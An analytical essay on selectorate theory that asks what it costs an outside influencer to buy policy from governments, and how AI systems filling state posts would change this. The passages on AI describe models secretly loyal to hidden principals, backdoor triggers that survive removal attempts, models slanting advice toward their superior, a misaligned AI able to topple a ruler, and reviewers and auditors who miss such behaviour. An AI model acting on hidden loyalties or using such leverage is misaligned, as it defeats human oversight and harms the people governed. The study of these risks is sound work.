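Suppose the example country has 20 plotters among its 10,000 residents. With a low threshold, the system flags 90 percent of the plotters and 1 percent of everybody else, which is 18 plotters and about 100 innocent people. With a high threshold, it flags half the plotters and 0.1 percent of everybody else, which is 10 plotters and about 10 innocent people, and the other 10 plotters remain free. The cautious ruler, who chooses the low threshold, therefore gives her police about six times as many people to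 arrest, most of them innocent.

Officials can resist systems that monitor them, as they did with China's Zero Trust. The system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. In 2019, local governments began to roll it back under pressure from their own bureaucrats. The ruler's supporters had in effect vetoed a system meant to control them. Such resistance would probably be less effective against a system that looked for plots rather than corruption, because a ruler would be much less willing to stop looking for traitors.

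Lian's objection no longer holds if machines can make the arrests too. Weber (2025) writes in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that Chinese surveillance is still corrupt, costly and dependent on a great deal of human effort, but that the party wants a system staffed by AI in the form of drones, autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. Until the party has that system, a police chief whose force might refuse to make arrests belongs to W, like a general.

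### When a machine counts as a supporter

The previous calculations treated every AI system as a tool, so each post it took over reduced W by one. A tool such as a radio may fail the ruler at a critical moment, but only a supporter can choose to withdraw his support or side with a challenger, depending on what he stands to gain or lose.

Suppose the leader of the example country relies on 300 equally important posts to stay in office and needs all of them. Copies of one AI model fill 270, and people fill the other 30. If the model is a tool that follows her orders, she has only 30 people to keep loyal. W therefore drops from 300 to 30, which lowers her price for a policy concession by almost three quarters.

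If the AI has aims of its own, it alone makes up nine tenths of the winning coalition. The leader can replace one of the thirty people who deserts with someone from a selectorate (S) of 10,000, but if the AI withdraws its support, she has to find 270 people at once who can do its work. She stays in office as long as the AI supports her, and she may not know what would make it stop.

Two hundred and seventy human officials could also bring her down by leaving together, but each would be afraid to leave first. Copies of one model might not have that problem, because they could all respond to the same situation in the same way, and a copy that shares its aims with the others has no career of its own to protect.

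The loyalty norm would give the present leader little help either, because the AI could expect to keep its place under a new leader. He would need the same 270 jobs done, and only the AI would have experience doing them. If the AI were certain to keep its place, the present leader would have to match a challenger's best offer for all 270 posts. She would keep about 1,200 units a round, compared with 20,780 when she has 300 human supporters.

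That figure assumes the AI would value public and private goods as people do, which it probably would not. It might want more computing power, or a promise that nobody will retrain it. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that authoritarian states cannot threaten AI systems into compliance or appeal to their honour or sense of sacrifice, so "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in the human sense. A ruler could still switch off or retrain an AI official, which gives her more control than she has over a general. But if she had nobody to replace it, switching it off would shut down most of her government.

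She could keep 270 trained people in reserve for that purpose. If the AI is a tool, automation increases what she keeps by about 7,200 units a round, so the reserve would cancel the gain if each person cost more than about 27 units. A working supporter in a coalition of 300 gets 43, so she would have to find people willing to wait for much less. The cost of the machines would further reduce what she could pay them without losing the gain.

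*Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models from different laboratories as advisers inside an organisation. Without being instructed to, the models made recommendations that tended to favour the personal interests of the person they reported to, at the organisation's expense. The effect was stronger when they reported to the chief executive than to the board or an outside auditor. These experiments suggest that current models behave neither quite like neutral tools nor like supporters who bargain.

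If this carried over to government, AI officials would favour their minister over the ruler. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI officials not to build power bases for themselves, but the officials might build one for the minister without his asking. That could make him harder to dismiss, and an influencer who won him over would also get his department's help. The ruler could respond by having every copy report to her, but she would then have 270 officials to supervise, and they might tell her what she wanted to hear.

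### Secret loyalties

An AI official may also serve someone the ruler has never met. A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one party while appearing to serve its users. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) calls that party the principal and gives a hostile state and an AI company executive as examples.

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that secret loyalties differ in when they activate and what they lead the model to do. At one extreme, a particular phrase triggers one prepared action. For instance, an AI official might approve a payment whenever an invoice contains a certain reference number. At the other extreme, the model continually judges for itself whether and how it could help its principal. It might leave an incriminating message out of an intelligence summary one day and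 recommend the principal's ally for promotion the next.

Researchers have already produced simple versions of secret loyalties. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes a 2024 experiment with models that wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the trigger failed. Kwon and colleagues report that it is already possible to train a downloadable model to have a secret loyalty that auditors miss if they can only question the model. They also mention a frontier model in public use that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

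None of these cases comes close to a model that could run a ministry for a hidden principal. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that such a model could do catastrophic harm only if three conditions hold at once, one of which is that the principal can train the AI to be loyal. Inserting a trigger is much easier than giving a model a lasting loyalty that guides its judgement in situations its trainers didn't foresee.

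If the model in the 300-post example is secretly loyal to an influencer, the influencer controls 270 posts while the ruler believes that she needs only thirty people. An influencer would normally have to approach officials one at a time, and any of them might report it. If it could tamper with the model before the ruler bought it, the work would be the same whether the model later filled one post or 270. It would also have no bribes to pay later and no official who might lose his nerve. It would have to win only the few engineers with access to the training, and if the influencer was the developer itself, it might not have to win anyone.

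A misaligned AI has no principal. As an outside influencer, it would have to bribe or deceive the leader, or persuade enough of her supporters to desert her. If it held these 270 posts, it could stop a policy or bring her down without winning anyone over, because it would already make up most of the coalition. To install a challenger, it would still need thirty people for the remaining posts, but it could recruit them from anywhere in the selectorate.

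An AI system that a ruler depends on might have no reason to replace her. Niu (2026) uses the history of imperial China to describe how a ruler can keep formal authority while the administrators between her and the state gain the practical power to govern. An AI system that selects the evidence and drafts the orders could gain power in the same way. Niu adds that such a system can make failures less visible to the public without making them less likely. The ruler might therefore see fewer complaints and conclude that the system was working well.

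### Several models and human checks

One objection is that a sensible ruler would not give all 270 posts to one model. She could divide them among models from different developers, so that no single system could bring her down.

How much this helps depends on how many empty posts the state can function with. Suppose it can function with 200 of its 300 posts filled, and that the thirty people stay loyal.

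| Who fills the other 270 posts | How many must desert to bring her down |
|---|---|
| One model | 1 |
| Three models with 90 posts each | 2 |
| Nine models with 30 posts each | 4 |
| 270 people | 101 |

The relevant count is the number of separate decisions to desert, and copies of the same model might make only one decision between them. Adding different models raises the count, but even with nine it remains far below the figure for human officials.

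The models also have to be independent. If each of three models independently has a 10 percent chance of turning against the leader, the risk that at least two do so is 2.8 percent. If all three share a flaw, because their developers used similar training data or one supplier tampered with all of them, the risk goes back up to 10 percent. Using more models also makes it more likely that at least one is disloyal, and with three independent models that chance is 27 percent. This would help an influencer who only wanted to spy on her government, since she would need only one disloyal model.

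Governments are not obviously moving towards independent models. FAI points out that offices in every branch of the American government draw on the same handful of frontier models, so a small bias in one model could affect thousands of memos and bill summaries at once. Congress, the courts and the president could then remain legally separate while relying on the same model for advice. Harari's list of the institutions an AI would have to get past in Washington would be less reassuring if the staff of those institutions all used the same AI.

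Testing could catch some disloyal models before a ruler deploys them. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams of auditors to find it. The only teams that found it had access to the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A ruler who rents a model from abroad would probably not have access to either.

Auditors have loyalties as well. In the United States, FAI objects that all the agencies able to look for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch, which would have little incentive to find a loyalty to itself. It wants Congress to create an evaluator that does not answer to the president, perhaps inside the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. An autocrat could set up an auditor too, but she would depend on its honesty if it answered only to her, and an auditor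 that answered to anyone else would be a rival centre of power.

People could also check the AI's decisions one by one. If each of the 270 AI officials made forty decisions a day, the thirty people left in the government would each have to review 360 a day, or one every 80 seconds of an eight-hour day. They would probably approve most of them unread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of an AI. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably.

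Checks would work better if people reviewed only the decisions that could bring down a government or start a war, and had the time and information to refuse them. These reviewers would be supporters in the full sense, since the ruler could not act without them. The ruler would have to keep them loyal, and an influencer would have to win them over or deceive them. A democracy might accept this dependence in order to restrain its leader, but it would defeat the purpose of an autocrat who bought the machines to stop relying on such people.

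## Whether coalition size can be measured and predicts more than democracy does

The example country assumes a coalition of exactly 30, 300 or 5,000 supporters to make the calculations possible. No real government publishes its coalition size (W), so researchers testing selectorate theory had to infer it from each country's institutions. Clarke and Stone (2008) argued in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* that the best-known tests had attributed the effects of democracy in general to coalition size.

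If coalition size (W) shapes what governments do, a dictator with 300 supporters should charge more for a policy concession than one with 30. If the cause is something else that democracies have, such as a free press or independent courts, the two dictators may be equally easy to redirect, and counting their supporters would not help an influencer.

### An index from 0 to 1

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) takes most of its data from Polity, a database that rates each country's political institutions. The book's measure of coalition size, W, gives a state one point for each of four features and divides the total by four. Clarke and Stone's 2006 draft of *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, which is longer than the published article, lists the features. A state gets one point if its government is not a military regime and another if it has stable political groups that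 compete for influence. The other two points are for how competitively and how openly it recruits its leaders, and states with hereditary rulers or unopposed elections lose points here.

The W score can therefore take only five values, from 0 to 1 in steps of a quarter. The S score has three values, one each for countries with no legislature, an appointed legislature and an elected legislature.

Nobody counts supporters to produce the score. A civilian monarchy with father-to-son succession and no competing parties would score 0.25, whether the king relies on eight relatives or 800 landowners. An influencer could learn from the score that W is probably smaller there than in France, but not how much smaller.

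All democracies should score 1, the top of the scale, for both W and S. *Building Blocks of Politics*, an overview of the theory on the forum LessWrong, points out that the book's data do not distinguish between kinds of parliamentary system, although the book says these systems require coalitions of different sizes.

The scores are also no help in testing the loyalty norm, because W and W/S have a correlation of 0.99 and are nearly impossible to separate statistically. They therefore cannot show whether a smaller selectorate makes policy concessions more expensive in real states, as it does in the example country.

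The four authors called their measures "crude and primitive" but thought them good enough to show whether politics in general follows the theory's predictions.

### How W got the credit for democracy

The W score correlates at 0.8 with the standard democracy score, so each accounts for about 64 percent of the variation in the other. To find out what W contributes by itself, a researcher has to compare states that differ in W but are about equally democratic and equally rich. A regression that controls for democracy and income can do this for thousands of observations at once.

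The four authors first predicted each country's democracy score from its W and S scores. They then controlled only for the residual, the part of the democracy score that the prediction missed. They often treated income the same way. This procedure, called residualization, attributes to W everything that W and democracy have in common.

Suppose that a full move from autocracy to democracy raises school enrolment by 10 points, and that coalition size (W) has no effect. In the four authors' data, the democracy score rises by about 1.01 for each unit of W. A regression with residualized democracy would therefore show W raising enrolment by 1.01 × 10, or about 10 points. Clarke and Stone prove that the estimate for W is the same as if the regression had left democracy out.

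Their re-analysis of savings found a net upward bias of 15.2 points from leaving out democracy and income. The 2003 book had estimated that going from the smallest coalition to the largest raised a country's savings rate by 12.6 points. Democracy was associated with lower savings, so leaving it out biased the estimate downwards by 1.01 × 7.74, or 7.8 points. Higher income was associated with higher savings, so leaving it out biased the estimate upwards by 3.69 × 6.24, or 23.0 points. Without the net bias, the estimate is −2.6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

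The table gives the estimated effect of going from the lowest W score to the highest, before and after Clarke and Stone replaced the residuals with the actual control variables.

| Outcome | 2003 estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Government spending (% of GDP) | +2.3 | −4.5 |
| Savings rate (%) | +12.6 | −2.6 (not significant) |
| Annual economic growth (points) | +1.7 | −0.5 (not significant) |
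| Political rights (seven-point scale) | +5.9 | +1.2 |
| Illiteracy (%) | −36.4 | −12.6 |
| Life expectancy (years) | +13.5 | +2.7 |

One of the book's most striking results was about growth. In its example, two societies start with an income of $2,000 a head. After a century, the one with a large coalition would have $23,627 a head and the other would still have $2,000. But in the corrected regressions, coalition size has no detectable effect on growth.

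The findings on civil liberties and corruption also disappeared, as did the finding that states with large coalitions are less likely to go to war. In one version of the war test, these states were significantly more likely to go to war.

Clarke and Stone re-estimated 70 effects. Twenty-eight were no longer significant, and another five were significant in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. Residualization had exaggerated 64 of the 70. The theory's predictions held best for ordinary public services. Large coalitions were still associated with more doctors, more trade and more measles vaccination, and those estimates were no smaller than before.

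Clarke and Stone accept that the theory could be right and the data too crude to show it. In this kind of test, a better-measured variable tends to pick up the effect of a cruder one it is correlated with. They therefore tried a more direct measure of W/S, the share of the electorate that voted for the parties in government. The political scientist G. Bingham Powell had compiled these figures for another purpose, covering twenty democracies between 1967 and 1994. Of the 32 tests Clarke and Stone repeated with this measure, two supported selectorate theory, ten contradicted it, seventeen gave no significant result, and three had too little data.

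That is a poor result, but Powell's measure also has problems. It covers only democracies, and the theory predicts much smaller differences among democracies than between a democracy and a dictatorship. It also counts the votes a government received rather than the number it needed, which is W. Labour won a third of the British vote in 2024, but under the model's rule for two-party parliaments, a quarter of the vote in the right constituencies would have been enough.

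### Which parts of democracy belong to W

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and their two coauthors (2008) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Retesting Selectorate Theory*. They accepted the criticism of residualization and ran new tests without it. In these tests, coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods, and it explained more of the variation than other aspects of democracy did for 25 of the 31.

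The two teams controlled for different things, which may explain why these results look incompatible with Clarke and Stone's. Clarke and Stone controlled for the whole democracy score, which contains three of the four components of the W score. Morrow and colleagues controlled only for elements of democracy that are not part of W. If competitive elections improve public health, Clarke and Stone's method can attribute some of that effect to the democracy score, while Morrow and colleagues' method attributes more of it to coalition size.

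Each choice is defensible. In selectorate theory, competitive elections matter because they force a leader to satisfy many people, so it seems unfair to remove their effect before testing for W. But elections also expose abuses, let voters punish incompetence and give losing parties a reason to wait for the next vote instead of rebelling. We can't separate these benefits from the effect of a larger coalition with a score that records only whether a country has competitive elections.

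The same problem arises if W works through democracy. Suppose a large coalition leads a government to protect civil liberties, and civil liberties help the economy grow. Clarke and Stone's growth regressions control for civil liberties, so they would hide this part of W's effect. The four authors had made a similar argument to Clarke and Stone, saying that democracy is itself a function of W. Clarke and Stone replied that, if so, the four authors had no reason to use residuals and should not have claimed that W had an effect independent of democracy.

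In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) returned to the question with better data. Their index uses ratings from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg that collects judgments from thousands of country experts. They tested how well the index and eight common measures of regime type predicted 30 kinds of government policy. The index generally predicted policy better than the other measures did, both across all states and within democracies and autocracies separately.

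The result for autocracies is the most useful one for an influencer, since a democracy score might not distinguish well between two dictatorships. But the tests compare how well rival models fit the data. They can show that the new index predicts policy better than a democracy score, but not that coalition size is the reason. The index also still infers coalition size from institutional features. An autocracy with a higher score may have a larger coalition, but an influencer could not tell from the score whether that coalition had fifty members or five thousand.

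### One score for China, Vietnam and North Korea

An index of institutions works best where institutions decide who matters. In many autocracies they do not, which is one reason *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* calls selectorate theory a blunt instrument for understanding autocracies. Deng Xiaoping, for example, directed China's economic reforms without ever holding the top office of the state or the party. Even after decades of study, specialists disagree about who belongs to China's selectorate. Susan Shirk emphasised the Central Committee, a body of senior party officials, but Dali Yang thought she had neglected retired party leaders and the army.

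Gallagher and Hanson tested the theory against the communist regimes that survived the collapse of the Soviet Union. In the 2003 data, China, Vietnam and North Korea have identical W and S scores for nearly the whole period. Yet China and Vietnam abandoned central planning, grew quickly and lifted huge numbers out of poverty, while North Korea stayed poor. If the theory were sufficient, all three should have ended up like North Korea.

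Elsewhere in Asia, W scores are sometimes misleading. The Philippines had higher scores than Taiwan or South Korea from 1950 to 1970, so under the theory it should have grown considerably faster, but it grew more slowly. Japan has had the highest possible score since the Second World War, although a narrow conservative alliance ran the country for most of that time.

The identical scores might mean only that the index is too coarse to detect real differences between China and North Korea. That explanation works less well for China's own history. Its policies changed enormously after 1978, but Gallagher and Hanson find no comparable change in the number of people at the top. The most visible change in that number was in 2002, when the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body, grew from seven members to nine.

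In their account, Deng changed who belonged to the elite and what its members wanted. He gave provincial officials more power and a larger share of the money from growth, and the party began to judge local officials by how fast their economies grew and how much foreign investment they attracted. These officials then had their own reasons to defend the reforms against hardliners. Mikhail Gorbachev, who faced similar opposition in the Soviet Union, never won over lower officials in this way. Vietnam's reformers split provinces so that a larger share of the country's Central Committee would support them.

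The selectorate model cannot represent any of this because all its supporters want the same things. Yet an influencer might have to offer much more to one coalition than to another of the same size. Ten generals who own export factories might demand a great deal before accepting a policy that frightens off foreign investors, while ten generals who live on smuggling might welcome it.

Gallagher and Hanson's other main objection is that the model treats roads, schools and a free press as a single public good. In the model, a ruler who restricts the press to reduce the risk of revolt must therefore cut schooling too, which China does not do. Between 1997 and 2001 its state firms laid off more than 30 million people. When workers went on strike, the authorities often paid the wages and pensions they were owed and imprisoned the organisers. Bueno de Mesquita himself has accepted the distinction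 between kinds of public good. In an article with George Downs, he attributed the success of governments like China's to their ability to supply some public goods while withholding those that help opponents organise, and did not mention the winning coalition.

However, the model is more compatible with Chinese-style growth than this criticism suggests. In the example country, the first 189 units of public goods pay for themselves through the tax they bring in. If public goods brought in twice as much tax, the first 756 units would pay for themselves, which is more than the 717 units that the leader with 5,000 supporters provides in the original example. A ruler with a small coalition can therefore provide good roads and schools if a productive workforce is profitable enough for the ruler, as it might be in a state without oil. An influencer could not tell from W alone which kind of small-coalition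 state it was dealing with.

### Asking experts instead of reading the rules

Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025) tried to measure coalitions more directly in *Behind the Throne*. They surveyed about 1,000 country experts on which social groups supported each regime and how large those groups were. The data cover about 2,000 regimes in almost 200 countries from 1789 to 2020.

The experts' answers confirm that autocracies usually have smaller coalitions than democracies. But coalition size also varies a great deal among autocracies, and differences in their institutions explain only part of that variation. Knutsen and colleagues conclude that inferring coalition size from institutions introduces considerable measurement error. This makes the 2003 scores less reliable, and probably to some extent any index built the same way.

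Their coalitions differ slightly from W. They count a group if it supports the regime and if losing its support would substantially increase the chance that the regime falls. In a democracy, that means the people who uphold the system of free elections, whichever party is in power, often including the urban middle class. An influencer could change a democracy's trade policy without turning the middle class against elections. The definition comes closer to W in a dictatorship, where the rulers and the regime are often the same. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, for example, the main supporters were Sunnis from around his home town of Tikrit.

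These data also allow a test that does not depend on Polity. Kiflemariam and Knutsen (2026), in *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival*, summarise evidence that regimes with larger coalitions last longer, even after controlling for the level of democracy. The pattern also holds within autocracies. So coalition size seems to contain information that a democracy score lacks.

This is not the pattern selectorate theory predicts for a dictatorship, though. The 2003 book argues that leaders last longest with a small coalition and a large selectorate. Part of the difference is that a regime can outlast its leaders, as Britain's system of government has outlasted dozens of prime ministers. Where a junta is the regime, the conflict with the theory is harder to avoid.

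How regimes fall may help explain this. Larger coalitions reduce the risk of a popular uprising, a threat the original selectorate model leaves out, but they do not appear to reduce the risk of a military coup. Kiflemariam and Knutsen still list a greater danger of coups among the drawbacks of a narrow coalition, though their own evidence on size does not support this. Selectorate theory predicts the reverse, because supporters in a small coalition have more to lose by deserting. These data therefore give an influencer hoping to finance a coup no clear reason to prefer small coalitions or large ones.

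The variety of supporters matters as well as their number. Among otherwise average regimes with the same number of supporters, one backed by a single social group has about a 10 percent chance of breaking down in a given year, and one backed by ten or more groups has less than a 4 percent chance. At those constant rates, the first regime would have a 35 percent chance of surviving a decade and the second at least a 66 percent chance. This fits Gallagher and Hanson's view that composition matters, although experts who already know that a regime collapsed may be inclined to judge its support as narrow.

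### Coalitions in the laboratory

Experiments can separate W from the rest of democracy because the researcher can change how many people a leader needs while keeping everything else the same. In *An Experimental Test of Selectorate Theory* (Bausch, 2014), participants played leaders and citizens under either democratic or autocratic rules. As the theory predicts, leaders under democratic rules spent more on public goods and their citizens were better off on average, while leaders under autocratic rules earned more for themselves.

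The experiment also included conflicts between groups. Bausch's own model suggested that democracies could make better use of their citizens' skills in these conflicts. He found some evidence that democratic groups organised more efficiently, but they did not win more often.

*Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory* (Bausch, 2015) reports a second experiment, which followed leaders and their supporters over several rounds. Each leader played a game against another group, divided the winnings among the members of their own group and then stood for re-selection. Some leaders needed a large coalition to stay in office and others a small one.

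Leaders with large coalitions relied heavily on public goods, while those with small coalitions were more likely to give private goods to particular people. Citizens who had supported a small-coalition leader received more private goods in later rounds than citizens who had not, but supporters of a large-coalition leader gained no such advantage. This future income produces the loyalty bonus in the model, and the country data could not isolate it. Small-coalition leaders also kept more for themselves as the game went on, which Bausch takes as a sign that they narrowed their coalitions once they felt secure.

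These experiments are the cleanest tests of the theory's incentives, because differences in wealth, history or press freedom between countries cannot explain the results. Participants who know the rules respond to them roughly as the model predicts, but the experiments do not measure how large the effect is in a real state, where a supporter could lose a career or his life rather than some experimental winnings, and where a large coalition means millions of people.

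Laboratory participants also know how many supporters the leader needs, while a colonel in a real regime may have to guess. He may join a plot that fails because he guessed too low, or stay loyal to a ruler whom he and one ally could have removed because he guessed too high. An influencer that trusted the laboratory results could therefore mispredict what the colonel will do even if it understood what he wants.

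### How precise a count an influencer could hope for

In a democracy, an influencer can estimate W from election law to within a factor of about two. A prime minister might need the support of between a quarter and half of the voters, depending on the electoral system and the number of parties. The uncertainty is far greater in a closed dictatorship such as North Korea, where estimates range from seven people to a couple of hundred.

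The example country shows how much such errors would matter. The first two rows of the table use the range for North Korea, and the last two use a quarter and a half of the selectorate. As before, the policy lowers every resident's satisfaction by one unit per round, and the leader is warned of any attempt to replace her.

| Supporters needed (W) | Buying the policy | Replacing the leader |
|---|---|---|
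| 7 | 260 | 48,000 |
| 200 | 1,600 | 36,700 |
| 2,500 | 4,650 | 6,800 |
| 5,000 | 5,200 | 2,200 |

In the dictatorship, an influencer that counted seven supporters when there were 200 would be wrong about W by a factor of almost thirty, but wrong about the price of the policy by a factor of only six. It would still be right to buy the policy instead of replacing the leader, because buying costs far less whether W is seven or 200.

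The coalition can be counted much more accurately in the democracy, but the influencer's decision is more sensitive to the count. Replacing the leader is cheaper than buying the policy if she needs half the voters, but more expensive if she needs only a quarter. The 2003 index gives both systems a score of 1, so an influencer would have to read the electoral law to find out which share she needs.

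No electoral law lists the people a dictator depends on. An expert survey may narrow them down to an ethnic group, the army or the families around one town, and a good intelligence service may narrow them further. But an influencer has to identify individual supporters to bribe them, and it could estimate W correctly and still pay a general the dictator doesn't depend on.

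## Whether outsiders pay less to move states with small coalitions

If leaders with small coalitions sell policy cheaply, records of what outsiders have paid them should show low prices. Foreign aid is the best documented payment, but researchers usually have to guess what the donor got for it. Bribes come closer to real prices because a briber knows what he is buying. Few bribers keep accounts, but Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service in the 1990s, kept receipts, contracts and videotapes.

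### Forty years of foreign aid

In 2007, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested their theory of aid on American payments since the Second World War. Two years later, they extended the test to all the aid that members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, gave directly to other governments between 1960 and 2001.

The results matched their predictions. Poor countries with small coalitions were the most likely to receive aid, but among recipients the amount rose with coalition size (W), wealth, and how much the country's policies mattered to the donor. These tests measure coalition size with a score based on institutions, so they cannot show how much one more supporter adds to the price.

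The example country shows why a leader who sells cheaply might make many deals and still receive little for each. Suppose the concession again lowers every resident's satisfaction by one unit per round. A hundred donors want it, and its value to them is spread evenly between zero and 6,000. Each donor who values the concession above the leader's lowest price buys it at that price.

| Supporters needed (W) | Price per deal | Donors who buy | Total paid |
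|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 560 | 91 | 51,000 |
| 300 | 2,000 | 67 | 133,000 |
| 5,000 | 5,200 | 13 | 69,000 |

The leader with 30 supporters makes the most deals and charges the least for each, which matches the pattern in the OECD data. But the leader with 300 supporters receives the most money overall, so a list of the largest aid recipients would be a poor guide to whose policies are cheap to buy.

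The OECD data have other possible explanations. Donors might give more to governments with large coalitions because they trust those governments to spend the money well, or because they get bigger concessions from them. Aid figures don't show what a donor received in return, so a high payment could mean that the leader was expensive to win over or that the concession was valuable.

Some aid may not be a payment for policy. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith see little sign of humanitarian motives among OECD donors. Werker (2012), in *The Political Economy of Bilateral Foreign Aid*, agrees that politics largely determines who receives aid. He cites a study in which colonial ties, votes at the United Nations, and being Egypt or Israel predicted aid far better than poverty did. But a donor can have political reasons for wanting the recipient to prosper, as the United States did when it helped rebuild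 Western Europe after 1945. Werker suspects that all but a small share of today's aid has some development purpose. If he is right, the data combine payments for policy with a great deal of ordinary assistance, which makes it hard to estimate the true price of a concession.

### Seats on the Security Council

The United Nations Security Council offers a better test, because a seat there suddenly makes a country's vote more valuable. Ten of its fifteen members serve two-year terms and cannot run for immediate re-election. Population is the only reliable predictor of who wins a seat, and African countries mostly take turns. A government's need for money has little effect on whether it wins one.

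Kuziemko and Werker (2006) found in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* that a country's American aid rose by 59 percent when it joined the Council as a temporary member. According to Werker, the increase was largest in years when the Council discussed important matters and disappeared once the country's term ended.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that much of the extra money went to governments that the United States had not been aiding before, while existing recipients got only a modest increase. This fits the idea that each leader has a minimum price for a vote. When votes become more valuable, a donor starts buying them from leaders who were previously too expensive, and it doesn't have to pay existing recipients much more.

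Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2010), in *The Pernicious Consequences of UN Security Council Membership*, then looked at what happened to the residents of member states. According to a 2009 draft of the paper, income per head grew by an average of 5.2 percent over the four years after a country's election to the Council, compared with 8.7 percent over four years for nonmembers. Members also restricted their press more and became slightly less democratic, while other countries became slightly more democratic.

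In the draft's comparison of members with non-members of similar size, wealth and level of democracy, only non-democracies suffered significant harm. Their growth was about five percentage points lower over the four years. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that autocrats sold their votes and used the money to tighten their hold on power, at their residents' expense.

The draft has much less evidence that donors got anything in return. Security Council members' military alliances moved slightly closer to those of the United States, but the difference was no longer significant when members were compared with similar countries. Their voting in the General Assembly, where all UN members have a vote, hardly changed. Neither measure covers votes in the Security Council, which are presumably what a donor would be paying for.

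It is also unclear whether aid caused the harm. Bashir and Lim (2013) looked only at members whose aid did not rise during their term and found the same poor results, again worse in non-democracies. These governments may have received something else. Other researchers have found that Council members get more loans from the International Monetary Fund and more World Bank projects. Smith and Vreeland (2023), in *UN Security Council membership*, find that elected members are also less likely to be attacked, and attribute this to protection by powerful states. Aid figures would then understate what governments receive for their votes. But if the benefits can take any of these forms, it is difficult to find a government that definitely received none, and so to test whether the benefits cause the harm.

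### Votes in the General Assembly

Countries that vote with the United States at the UN tend to receive more American aid. The United States might be buying their votes, or it might be giving aid to governments that already agree with it. Carter and Stone (2010), in *Sincere or Strategic?*, tried to separate the two explanations using a change in American law. Since 1985 the State Department has had to list the UN votes it considers important, and the government's aid agency has had to take those votes into account.

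They studied about 14,000 votes cast by aid recipients on these issues between 1985 and 2001. For each country and year, they predicted American aid from what the United States had promised and what it had paid the year before. They counted aid well below the predicted range as a punishment if the country had voted against the United States, and aid well above it as a reward if the country had voted with the United States.

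A statistical model in which governments consider the likely American response before voting fits the data much better than one in which they ignore it. Carter and Stone conclude that aid changes votes. But it did not change many, since recipients still voted against the United States about two thirds of the time and seldom suffered for it.

The table gives their estimates for an otherwise typical recipient on a resolution that the United States opposed.

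| | Autocracy | Democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of voting against the United States | 94% | 82% |
| Chance of losing aid after doing so | 2.8% | 7.1% |
| Chance of extra aid after voting with the United States | 0.3% | 2.9% |

Carter and Stone see this as evidence against Bueno de Mesquita and Smith. If autocrats make policy concessions for less aid, the United States should use aid most actively to influence them. But it was more than twice as likely to punish a democracy as an autocracy, and almost ten times as likely to reward a democracy. Democracies had stronger reasons to oppose the United States, yet they voted with it more often because its threats and promises to them were more believable.

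Pakistan is their main illustration, because it moved from autocracy to democracy and back. By their measure, the United States punished or rewarded Pakistan for its UN votes in nine of its eleven democratic years but only one of its seven autocratic years, although its voting hardly changed. However, the United States suspended most aid to Pakistan in 1990 over Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, so some of the apparent punishments for UN votes were probably for the programme instead.

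Both theories could be right about different concessions. Carter and Stone suggest that aid to autocrats usually pays for something lasting, such as a military base or a stable region, which donors will not risk losing over a UN vote. They also find that the United States is especially reluctant to punish poor autocracies, whose governments might collapse without the money. A dictator may therefore be hard to threaten even if buying her cooperation takes little money. Once a donor depends on her for a base, it needs her to stay in office, so she can oppose it on other issues at little risk. An influencer that did not care whether she stayed in office could more convincingly threaten to stop paying her.

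### How the Kyrgyz government raised its price

The leader with thirty supporters in the example country would accept 560 for the concession but would want more. If she could charge each donor the full value of the concession to that donor, her average deal would bring in about 3,300, compared with 4,000 for the leader with 300 supporters and 5,600 for the leader with 5,000. She would still be the cheapest of the three, but the most expensive would cost less than twice as much, instead of nine times as much.

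Wang (2021), in *Bargaining power and U.S. military aid in the post-cold war era*, tried to measure who does better in such negotiations. The study uses each country's characteristics to predict how much military aid it should receive from the United States. It then divides the gap between the prediction and the actual amount into three parts: the recipient's success in pushing the amount up, the United States' success in pushing it down, and chance. (The technique is called a two-tiered stochastic frontier.)

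On average the United States paid 4 percent less than predicted, and in the median case 6 percent less. This suggests a slight overall advantage, but results varied a great deal between deals. The method infers bargaining from the variation that a country's known characteristics don't explain, so a government that made an unusually valuable concession could look like a skilful negotiator. The predictions also reflect what the United States normally pays, so a leader who received the predicted amount could still be getting several times the least she would have accepted.

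Kyrgyzstan, a poor country of about five million people, shows how a government can get more. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States wanted airfields close to Afghanistan and obtained them in Kyrgyzstan and neighbouring Uzbekistan. Uzbekistan expelled the Americans in 2005, after they criticised its government over a massacre. Werker reports that in 2006 a new Kyrgyz government complained that the base contracts had enriched the previous regime's friends, and demanded $200 million in rent, a hundred times as much as before. It settled for $18 million in rent as part of a $150 million aid package.

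Early in 2009, President Kurmanbek Bakiyev announced in Moscow that the Americans had 180 days to leave. Russia had offered him a $300 million loan, a $150 million grant and forgiveness of most of a $180 million debt. The United States then increased the rent, promised more aid and kept its access. It also had to award lucrative supply contracts to Bakiyev's associates, and the theory predicts that an autocrat will take part of his payment this way.

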